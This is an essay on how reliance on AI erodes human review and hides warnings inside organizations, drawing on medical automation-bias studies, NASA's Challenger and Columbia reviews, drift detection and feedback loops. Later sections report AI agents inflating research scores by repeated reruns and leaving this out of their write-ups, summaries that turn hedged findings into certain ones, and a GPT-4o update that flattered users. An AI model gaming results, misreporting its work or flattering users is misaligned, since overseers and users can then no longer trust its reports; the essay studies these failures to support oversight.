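*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment that resembles drift on a small scale. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment had no group that saw early mistakes, so it can't show how much the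 first ten suggestions contributed to the later errors.

People also tend to miss what the AI misses. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

Training may not prevent this. Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those who received sound advice from a chatbot scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent. Participants could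 ignore the chatbot, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may be the loss of good help rather than harm from bad help. A third group without the chatbot would have shown how much each contributed.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial in which the problem was much smaller. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120. Harm in the strict sense, where a pathologist adopted the AI's error, occurred in 12. Accuracy improved more often than it declined.

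The pathologists rarely saw an error, yet they caught a larger share of errors than the radiologists, who saw them in 30 per cent of cases. A simple version of the low-prevalence argument would predict the opposite. The tasks differ too much for this to refute the argument, but rarity is evidently not the only influence. How easily a person can check the answer may matter more. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when it points to something the doctor can easily inspect, and less when checking its conclusion takes as much thought as reaching one independently. If he is right, organizations should worry most about AI that writes long analyses, where the second premise applies most strongly.

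Automation bias may not depend on the adviser being a machine. When researchers gave physicians wrong advice, the physicians' accuracy fell about equally whether the advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Most of these experiments measure people's responses to AI at one point in time, so they show that reviewers are vulnerable to the bias but not that their review loosens over the years.

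### When reviewers lose the skill to review

A warning can make an inattentive reviewer pay attention again, but it cannot restore lost skill. A reviewer who no longer knows how to do the work would miss a fault even when looking straight at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this danger in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

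*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It points out that someone using an agent has to pursue a goal while supervising the agent, whose plans and actions appear faster than anyone can read. It is a position paper that collects evidence for one side. The best direct tests come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

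In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before the doctors' clinics introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, and the rest in the three months after, when the doctors were routinely using the AI in other examinations. The share of unassisted examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

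Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain.

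The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for an AI-dependent organization than for the doctors, because such an organization resembles the Polish clinics. It uses AI all the time and needs people's unaided skill at short notice when the AI fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

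A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise this objection and accept that it applies to their own trial.

The objection is most serious for people who are still learning. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found larger growths in 31.9 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 39.5 per cent with it. After the researchers removed it, the rate was 36.3 per cent, not significantly different from the starting rate. The AI had helped the doctors while they used it, but they showed no lasting gain in skill. One could have expected some improvement, because they had gained more than a year of practice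 by then. There was no comparison group that trained without AI, so nobody can tell whether the AI held them back. Even the finding of no change is uncertain, because some of the doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, when their patients were older and more often had symptoms.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill to supervise the AI. They cite early evidence that people who write essays with a chatbot show less connectivity between brain regions, but a brain measurement during one task is weak evidence of what someone can do later without help.

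Among coding sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found verified success in 15 per cent of those with expert users and 4 per cent of those with novices. Around 80 per cent of sessions with intermediate or expert users achieved at least partial success, compared with 60 per cent for novices. An organization might therefore lose some expertise with little effect on its results, as long as its staff keep a working knowledge of the job. However, the figures may be biased, because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, which is also more likely in a session that the user rescues.

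### Decaying scrutiny or a better way to supervise?

This evidence could mean that people stop checking because checking is tedious and seldom finds anything, or that they sensibly stop approving every step and save their attention for plans and for moments when the agent makes mistakes. The same person could be doing both, as Claude Code users may be when they approve commands with little scrutiny but reject 39 per cent of plans.

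An approval rate cannot distinguish the two readings, any more than a rejection rate can. Someone has to find out which outputs were faulty, by planting known errors or by following the work after approval. The readings then make different predictions:

| Evidence | If scrutiny is decaying | If people are supervising better |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on the same faulty outputs | Lower for reviewers with more experience of the AI | At least as high for them |
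| Interruptions of an agent | Little connection with its mistakes | Concentrated where it is making mistakes |
| Serious errors found after approval | A growing share of all serious faults | A steady or falling share |
| A switch to a less reliable model | Approval rate hardly changes | Approval rate soon drops |

The evidence suggests that people get worse at reviewing permission prompts. The testers' catch rate fell within a single session, and the sensible response was to stop depending on those prompts. Anthropic's change of default looks more like learning than drift, because the company ran a test that its new check could have failed. Whether code review also gets worse is still unclear, because nobody has checked how many faults the GitHub reviewers let through. The claim that experienced users actively monitor their agents also needs testing, to see whether they interrupt at the right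 moments.

Breast screening shows that such tests are possible on a large scale. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support, which reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. The AI-supported readers found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which is the nearest thing screening has to a count of missed cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the reduction in human reading had not let more cancers through. However, the trial did not follow the same radiologists over the years to see whether they kept reading as carefully.

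## Structural secrecy when AI summarizes and filters information

The doctors and programmers in the studies of human review could look at the original mammogram or code, but a manager who reads an AI's summary of a report usually sees only what the AI kept. Reading the summary carefully will not reveal a warning that the AI left out. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, where division of labour, hierarchy and condensed reporting made the seriousness of a problem hard to see, even though no one concealed it.

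### Two pages and ten minutes

Senior NASA officials did not grasp how serious the O-ring erosion was, and Vaughan traced this to the way the agency passed information upwards. The presidential commission thought that middle managers had suppressed information about the O-rings, but Vaughan disagreed because everyone involved in the reviews knew about the erosion.

Before each launch, NASA held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review, which was adversarial and open to all, to test the engineers' risk assessments. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. By the top tier, only two pages and ten minutes remained, and the contradictory data and ambiguity were gone. This could happen without bad faith, because a presenter with ten minutes will naturally give the conclusion and leave out an argument that colleagues have already settled.

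Vaughan describes mixed, weak and routine signals that misled the engineers, as well as missing signals that never reached the people who could have intervened. Safety staff were especially likely to miss them. In her chapter for NASA's history volume, she explains that safety staff relied on the project groups for engineering information, and that the internal safety offices could not run their own tests to challenge it. Nobody told a safety representative about the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. Regulators who depend on AI developers for information are in a similar position.

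Too much information can also hide a problem. The commission found that the length of NASA's list of critical items made each entry seem less serious. Senior officials therefore needed someone to condense and rank what they read.

Condensed reporting only partly explains the Challenger accident. The engineers at the lowest tier had recommended flying, so even with a perfect summary, the top reviewers would have read that the risk was acceptable. But condensing the reports removed the conflicting evidence, which someone new to the problem might have interpreted differently.

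### The Columbia slide

While Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, assessed the foam strike and presented their findings in PowerPoint slides. Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies how people display evidence, analysed one of them. Its title, in the largest type, suggested that test data gave grounds for confidence in the shuttle's tiles. Near the bottom, in smaller type, the engineers noted that the strike was far outside the test conditions. They estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches (about 31 litres), compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

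The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced the slide and criticized NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides" in place of technical papers. Tufte reports in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* that a second expert group reached the same view in 2005.

The engineers had included the caveat, but they put it where a busy reader would probably miss it, under a title that suggested the opposite. Anyone who tests AI summaries only by checking that each caveat is present would have passed this slide.

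Some information was already hidden before the slide was made. Boeing's engineers had predicted the damage with a computer model called Crater. In NASA's history volume, Brown, a historian of technology, argues that they were unaware of the model's limits because a computer now did calculations that engineers had once worked through by hand.

Design Observer (2003) complained that Tufte had already blamed bad information design for Challenger and was now blaming it for Columbia. The complaint is partly fair, because a clearer slide might not have changed the managers' minds. Some NASA engineers were worried enough to seek satellite images of the wing, and managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed the proper procedure.

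A short briefing can also help loosen a standard. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, tests showed that several of the rings that attached the boosters to the external tank were too weak. The chair of one meeting lowered the required safety factor from 1.4 to 1.25 to accommodate the launch schedule, after a "cursory briefing" and no full technical review, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

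### What changes when AI does the condensing

At NASA, every summary took somebody time to write, which limited how many there were. With AI, a summary takes almost no time, so people can add one wherever reading is tedious. An engineer might have AI draft a report from test notes. A team leader might then have AI shorten it, a division might have AI merge it with twenty others, and an executive might read only an AI digest of the result. The information has then been condensed four times, though the organization chart may not have changed.

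AI also gives every report the same fluent style. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports that reviewers comparing human and AI summaries associated grammatical errors and choppy prose with human writers, and took an absence of errors and omissions as a sign of AI. A manager who could once tell from the writing that a report was rushed may lose that clue. The human experts also added cautions from their own judgement, such as that it was "too premature" to draw a firm conclusion. An AI that keeps strictly to its source would leave out such cautions.

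When AI ranks alerts, it can hide a warning without altering its text, because few people read to the end of a long list. A model that learns from how staff classified earlier problems will also learn their mistakes. NASA's engineers treated foam damage as a maintenance matter from the first flight, so a model trained on their records would probably have ranked it low. Simple dashboards make this worse. Tufte objects to the red, yellow and green markers in government briefings because the colours don't show uncertainty or past error.

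Finally, the same model may do the condensing at every level. Suppose a caveat has to pass through four layers, and each keeps it with probability 0.8. If the layers act independently, the caveat reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Now suppose that all four layers use one model with a fixed blind spot. It always keeps four kinds of caveat out of five and always drops the fifth. The table gives the share of caveats that reach the top at least once, assuming that all five kinds are equally common:

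| Route to the top | Layers drop caveats independently | Layers share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | 80% | 80% |
| Four summaries in a row | 41% | 80% |
| Two separate summaries of the original | 96% | 80% |
| Ten reports of one problem, each through four summaries | 99.5% | 80% |

With four summaries in a row, a single model preserves more caveats than independent layers do, because whatever survives its first summary survives the rest. But the fifth kind of caveat, which the model always drops, never gets through, however often people report the problem. With independent layers, repeated reports of a persistent fault like the O-ring erosion would almost certainly get through eventually. A second summary from the same model adds no new information, but a manager who compares the two may take their agreement as confirmation.

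### How much caution AI summaries lose

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports five times in a row, each time working from their own previous version. Another AI model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgements matched the consensus of 129 human raters better than the average rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

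Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40 per cent after five. If each pass had independently affected 20 per cent of the sentences still unchanged, the figure after five would have been 67 per cent. If the model had a fixed blind spot, the figure would have stayed at 20 per cent. On the science sentences, most of the change came in the first pass, which is closer to the blind-spot case.

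Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The models changed certainty most often when they rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, doing so in 44 to 75 per cent of sentences. By the same measure, human journalists changed it in 24 per cent of their published versions, though their task was not exactly the same. Larger models were only sometimes better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56 per cent of the news sentences, compared with 75 per cent for Haiku, but the largest GPT model was no better than the smallest.

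These figures probably overstate the problem for longer texts. When the models worked on whole documents, certainty shifted in 15 to 25 per cent of the claims from academic abstracts and in only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues did not check this version of their measure as thoroughly against human judgement.

A summary can also leave out the limits on where a finding applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the group it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. In one case, the AI model DeepSeek changed a finding that a vascular procedure "was safe" in certain patients to "a safe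 and effective treatment option".

For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Results varied widely by model. On abstracts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

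The measure is so strict that a summary counts as broader if it changes the researchers' statement that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats to "does not", a change that would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. But the experts passed the same measure.

Medical handovers more closely resemble reporting inside an organization, because doctors use written summaries to pass patients to one another. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used 1,200 clinical documents in which a program had labelled 9,184 statements by degree of certainty. When three models wrote handover summaries, they kept 50 to 55 per cent of the conditions mentioned. Of those, 43 to 46 per cent kept the same level of certainty, and 38 to 42 per cent became definite statements. Multiplying the two shares shows that about 24 per cent of the original statements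 appeared in the summaries with their level of certainty unchanged.

A good summary leaves things out, so the loss of conditions matters less than the change in certainty. The figure for that change is approximate. In a human check, about 82 per cent of the program's markings were correct, and just over a third of the statements were plain denials, such as "no evidence of" a disease, rather than expressions of doubt. Still, the errors were mostly toward greater certainty, and the models made a statement more tentative only about 2 per cent of the time.

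Instructions help if they are specific. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. When Belem and colleagues added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, the share of news sentences with shifted certainty fell from 64 to 42 per cent, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. Du and colleagues told models to keep hedged statements hedged, which raised the share with the right certainty to at most 63 per cent.

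AI often works from text that is already less cautious than the full source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on a small set of journals and found that, in some fields, it read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. Information about uncertainty may be lost most often when risks are severe. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities in more serious scenarios.

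None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and none followed a warning through the layers of a real organization. They show that AI summaries tend to be less cautious than their sources, but not how often this has led managers to make worse decisions.

### When agents report on their own work

An AI agent that writes up its own work controls what its readers learn, much as NASA's project groups did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU computing each to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

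Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better one. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

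Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Similarly, the two-page top tier of NASA's review could omit important information without stating anything false. The causes may differ, though, because NASA's engineers believed in their risk assessments, while the transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

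The test covered one task and two models, so it cannot show how often agents report this way. To find the problem, Epoch AI's researchers had to read the transcripts and know what a good result would look like. Similarly, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers rejected the results. A manager who saw only the write-up would have had much less information to judge the work by. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Clark quotes in the newsletter *Import AI*, warn that when an agent reports a wrong number confidently, "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

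Asking another AI to condense such reports may not help. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

### When AI would reveal what a hierarchy drops

Vaughan's own research is a good argument for using AI to search records. She began with newspaper accounts of the commission's public hearings, then treated the commission's 250-page summary volume as primary data, which she later called a mistake. The summary misled her about Leon Ray's memo, among other things, and she discovered the error only when she read the original. In this case, the summary made NASA look worse, so summaries can add alarm as well as remove it.

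Her book took about ten years, and few organizations can pay someone to read 122,000 pages. AI can routinely search records of that size. Before the Challenger launch, it could have charted temperature against booster damage for every flight, which nobody in the work group thought to do. It could also have found the warnings that Ray's branch chief sent in 1978 and 1979. But someone would have had to ask the right question, or tell the AI to look for patterns that nobody had asked about.

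The second part of Du and colleagues' study suggests that what a model is asked to do matters a great deal. When asked directly how certain individual statements were, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78 per cent correctly, but its summaries had preserved the right level of certainty less than half the time. An organization might therefore learn more by asking AI to list every doubt, exception and disagreement in a set of records than by asking for a summary. People would still need to judge the list, because the model ranked five statements by certainty entirely correctly only 48 per cent of the time.

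AI should reduce structural secrecy when it works from raw records and its readers can open the passages it cites. In the four-layer example, a single pass over the original keeps 80 per cent of caveats, twice as many as four independent layers. It also matters who asks the questions. NASA's safety staff would have gained most from a search tool they controlled, because they would no longer have relied on the project groups to tell them what was serious. Little would have changed if those groups had chosen the records and written the prompts.

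AI is more likely to increase structural secrecy when it summarizes reports that people or models have already summarized, especially if one model does all the summarizing and nobody measures what it leaves out. Time pressure encourages this, because busy executives want shorter documents and have little reason to open the original when the summary reads well.

In either case, AI will miss some signals because it can search only what people have recorded, and it may repeat their judgement of what is normal. Vaughan found no series of memos in which people worried about the foam, and nobody required Alaska Airlines' technicians to write down how much the jackscrew had worn.

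## How model drift and organizational drift feed each other

Alaska Airlines had no record of how much the jackscrew had worn. An organization that relies on AI usually has plenty of records, because software can log every output and correction. But if reviewers have become careless, the log of their corrections will understate the errors. Model drift, a change in how well a model performs in use, may then go unnoticed, and the low error count may encourage people to check even less.

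### Three ways a model can drift

An insurer might use a model to predict whether a claim is fraudulent (*y*) from its details (*x*). Their joint probability is P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*|*x*) × P(*x*), where P(*x*) describes how often each kind of claim arrives and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a claim of a given kind is fraudulent. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(*x*) while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same, as when the insurer starts selling to younger drivers. Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*) while P(*x*) stays the same. For example, if staged accidents become more common, a claim is more likely to be fraudulent than one with the same details was last year. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution.

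The model itself can also change, usually because its supplier updates it. Each form of drift has its own method of detection:

| What changes | Usual way to detect it | Does it need correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(*x*) | Compare recent inputs with an older reference set | No |
| The relation, P(*y*\|*x*) | Compare predictions with what turned out to be true | Yes |
| The model | Send it the same inputs again and compare its outputs | Only to judge whether it got worse |

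*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that without the correct answers, known as labels, a monitor can detect only drift that alters the inputs, so it misses a change in P(*y*|*x*) alone. Labels also often arrive late. An insurer, for example, may take months to establish fraud. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) therefore recommends using a shift in the inputs as an early warning. This warning is rough because a model that has learned from enough young drivers will cope with more of them.

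### Updates from the supplier

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often providers change their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses that software uses to call a particular model) and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, although about six would be expected at the average rate. Among the providers they asked about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

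This check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it needs probabilities that fewer than a quarter of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model alters the reply, and it has been run on 131 endpoints. Both methods can detect that something changed, but not whether the model now does its job worse.

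Neither would have caught the faults described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, because the model behind the endpoint had not changed. Anthropic had made three changes to the software around it in March and April 2026. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make replies faster, and told users why. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent kept losing the record of why it was doing things. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the agent's code worse. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

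The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. The company says that specific examples reported by users allowed it to find the faults. Customers who approved the agent's code without reading it would have had few such examples to report.

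### When reviewers supply the labels

Many organizations have no independent source of correct answers, so they treat an output as correct if a reviewer approved it. Suppose a model's true error rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent, while the reviewers, who have come to defer to it, let their catch rate fall from 90 to 40 per cent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 2% | 6% |
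| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that reviewers record | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Escaped errors | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Recorded errors rise by a third, from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent, which the manager could mistake for a bad month. Escaped errors rise eighteenfold, from 40 to 720 a day at 20,000 outputs a day. If the catch rate had fallen to 30 per cent, recorded errors would have stayed at 1.8 per cent. At 20 per cent, they would have dropped to 1.2 per cent, and the manager would have seen what looked like an improvement.

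The example assumes that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become more common, although the low-prevalence effect suggests that people become more alert when there is more to find. But reviewers form their habits while the model makes few errors, and a change in the world or in the model may produce errors of a kind they have not seen before. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the catch rate fell by an even larger proportion than in the example.

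The organization can correct the figures only if it measures the catch rate independently. A manager who assumes that reviewers still catch 90 per cent of errors would divide 2.4 by 0.9 and estimate the true error rate at 2.7 per cent, less than half the actual rate.

### Resetting the alarm

Suppose the organization has an alarm that sounds when the recorded error rate rises more than a quarter above its usual level. The usual level is 1.8 per cent, so the alarm is set at 2.25 per cent, and it sounds when the rate reaches 2.4 per cent. Staff investigate and find that reviewers corrected every recorded error. They would find this however many errors reviewers had missed, because an error is recorded only when someone catches it. Staff see nothing wrong, so they make 2.4 per cent the new usual level, which raises the alarm threshold to 3 per cent.

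At the old catch rate, the alarm would have sounded before escaped errors passed 0.25 per cent of outputs, but at the new rate it does not sound until they reach 4.5 per cent. Anyone who reviews the decision later will see only that staff raised a limit from 2.25 to 3.

This argument is based on how alarms work, and no survey of how often staff reset them supports it. Resetting an alarm closely resembles how NASA's engineers compared new erosion with erosion they had already accepted. Each reset can be reasonable on its own, because many shifts in the inputs are harmless and people soon ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. A reset is justified if staff have checked a sample of approved outputs and found no more errors than before, but it is dangerous if their only evidence is the record that set off the alarm.

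Software can also reset a baseline without anyone deciding to. The monitor that Chauvin and colleagues built compares each day's replies with those of the day before, and judges the difference against the endpoint's recent variation. This works well for dating a sudden change, but two days after the change, both sets of replies come from the new model and the monitor no longer detects it. A change spread over many weeks might never trigger the monitor. To measure how much a model has changed since it was approved for use, an organization has to keep the original replies for comparison.

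### Retraining on the organization's own decisions

If the organization also uses reviewers' decisions to retrain the model, the model can learn their mistakes. For example, a model might learn the most common answer for each kind of case and keep making the same error in one kind. If reviewers catch that error 90 per cent of the time, most of the new examples will have the right answer, and retraining should remove the error. But if they catch it only 40 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the new examples will have the wrong answer, and retraining will teach the model to keep giving it. The same reviewers will then usually label that wrong answer as correct.

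Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with intensive care records. The model's false positive rate (the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags) rose by an amount that depended on how much clinicians trusted the model. AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was misleading, possibly because it stays the same when every patient's score rises by the same amount, even though more healthy patients then cross the alert threshold.

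Continual updates made the model more vulnerable than refitting it on all the data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, also reports that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. Clinicians made the old records before they had seen the model's advice, but those records are also the least informative about anything that has changed since. An organization facing real concept drift therefore has to trade off keeping the model current against limiting the model's influence on its own training data.

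Loops like this don't always become unstable. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models whose outputs enter the training data of later models, and found that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The loop is more stable if the model reproduces the mix of answers in its data. Suppose 60 per cent of ambiguous complaints concern billing. A model that always picks the likelier label will mark all of them as billing, and its successor will learn from those labels. A model that picks billing 60 per cent of the time passes on the original mix, but it will get more individual complaints wrong.

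OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a trivial habit, mentioning goblins in metaphors, spread in a similar way through the company's models. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured creature words. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also appeared outside that personality, and model outputs containing it entered later training data. When staff first measured the habit, use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent, which "did not look especially alarming". By the time they found the cause, the next model was already in training. The same loop could spread a slightly wrong way of reading a contract, which would be harder to detect because staff could not search for a particular word.

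### Predictions that change what they predict

Even labels recorded honestly can mislead if people act on the predictions. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. Developers ordinarily choose a model θ to minimize its average loss on data from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model, so the quantity to minimize is the performative risk, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where ℓ is the loss and the examples *z* come from D(θ), the distribution that results from using θ. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers optimize the model and its use then shifts the data.

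*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10 per cent of a group would default at the normal rate and 20 per cent at the higher one. If the model predicts 20 per cent, the lender charges more and 20 per cent default. If it predicts 10 per cent, the lender charges the normal rate and 10 per cent default. Both predictions are stable, meaning that retraining on the results wouldn't change them, and the lender's accuracy figures can't show which is better for anyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering. The lender could improve its accuracy by learning more about its borrowers or by steering them towards the outcome it predicted.

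The same can happen in medicine, with worse results. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever the treatment, doctors may treat them less aggressively, and those patients will then do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a set of models that harm a group of patients when used, yet still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also proves that a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed nothing. A useful model may therefore appear less accurate once people start using it.

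*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Recalibrating the model to fit those outcomes will weaken warnings that were working, a danger that *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls "updating away useful signals". Scotland's health service faced a similar problem when it replaced a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see the old score and might act on it, so data from those years partly reflect its influence.

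Recent theory does not solve this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies how to make forecasts that shape outcomes and still match them, but the lender's forecasts matched the outcomes in both cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) overstates its case in claiming that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people, since a prediction that nobody sees has no effect.

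Hospitals can use that exception by running silent trials. In a silent trial, a model runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its predictions, so the predictions cannot influence the outcomes. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUC was generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records. Drift in the data may explain part of the shortfall. But some information that seemed available in the stored records was not available when the models ran on live data, and some data fields did not match properly.

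Those two faults would have been there from the first day, so they are not drift. They matter here because a hospital that skipped the silent trial and took its first months of use as the baseline would never have seen performance fall. It would have accepted the lower level as normal without anyone lowering a standard.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

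The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. Managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and they decided to launch the update.

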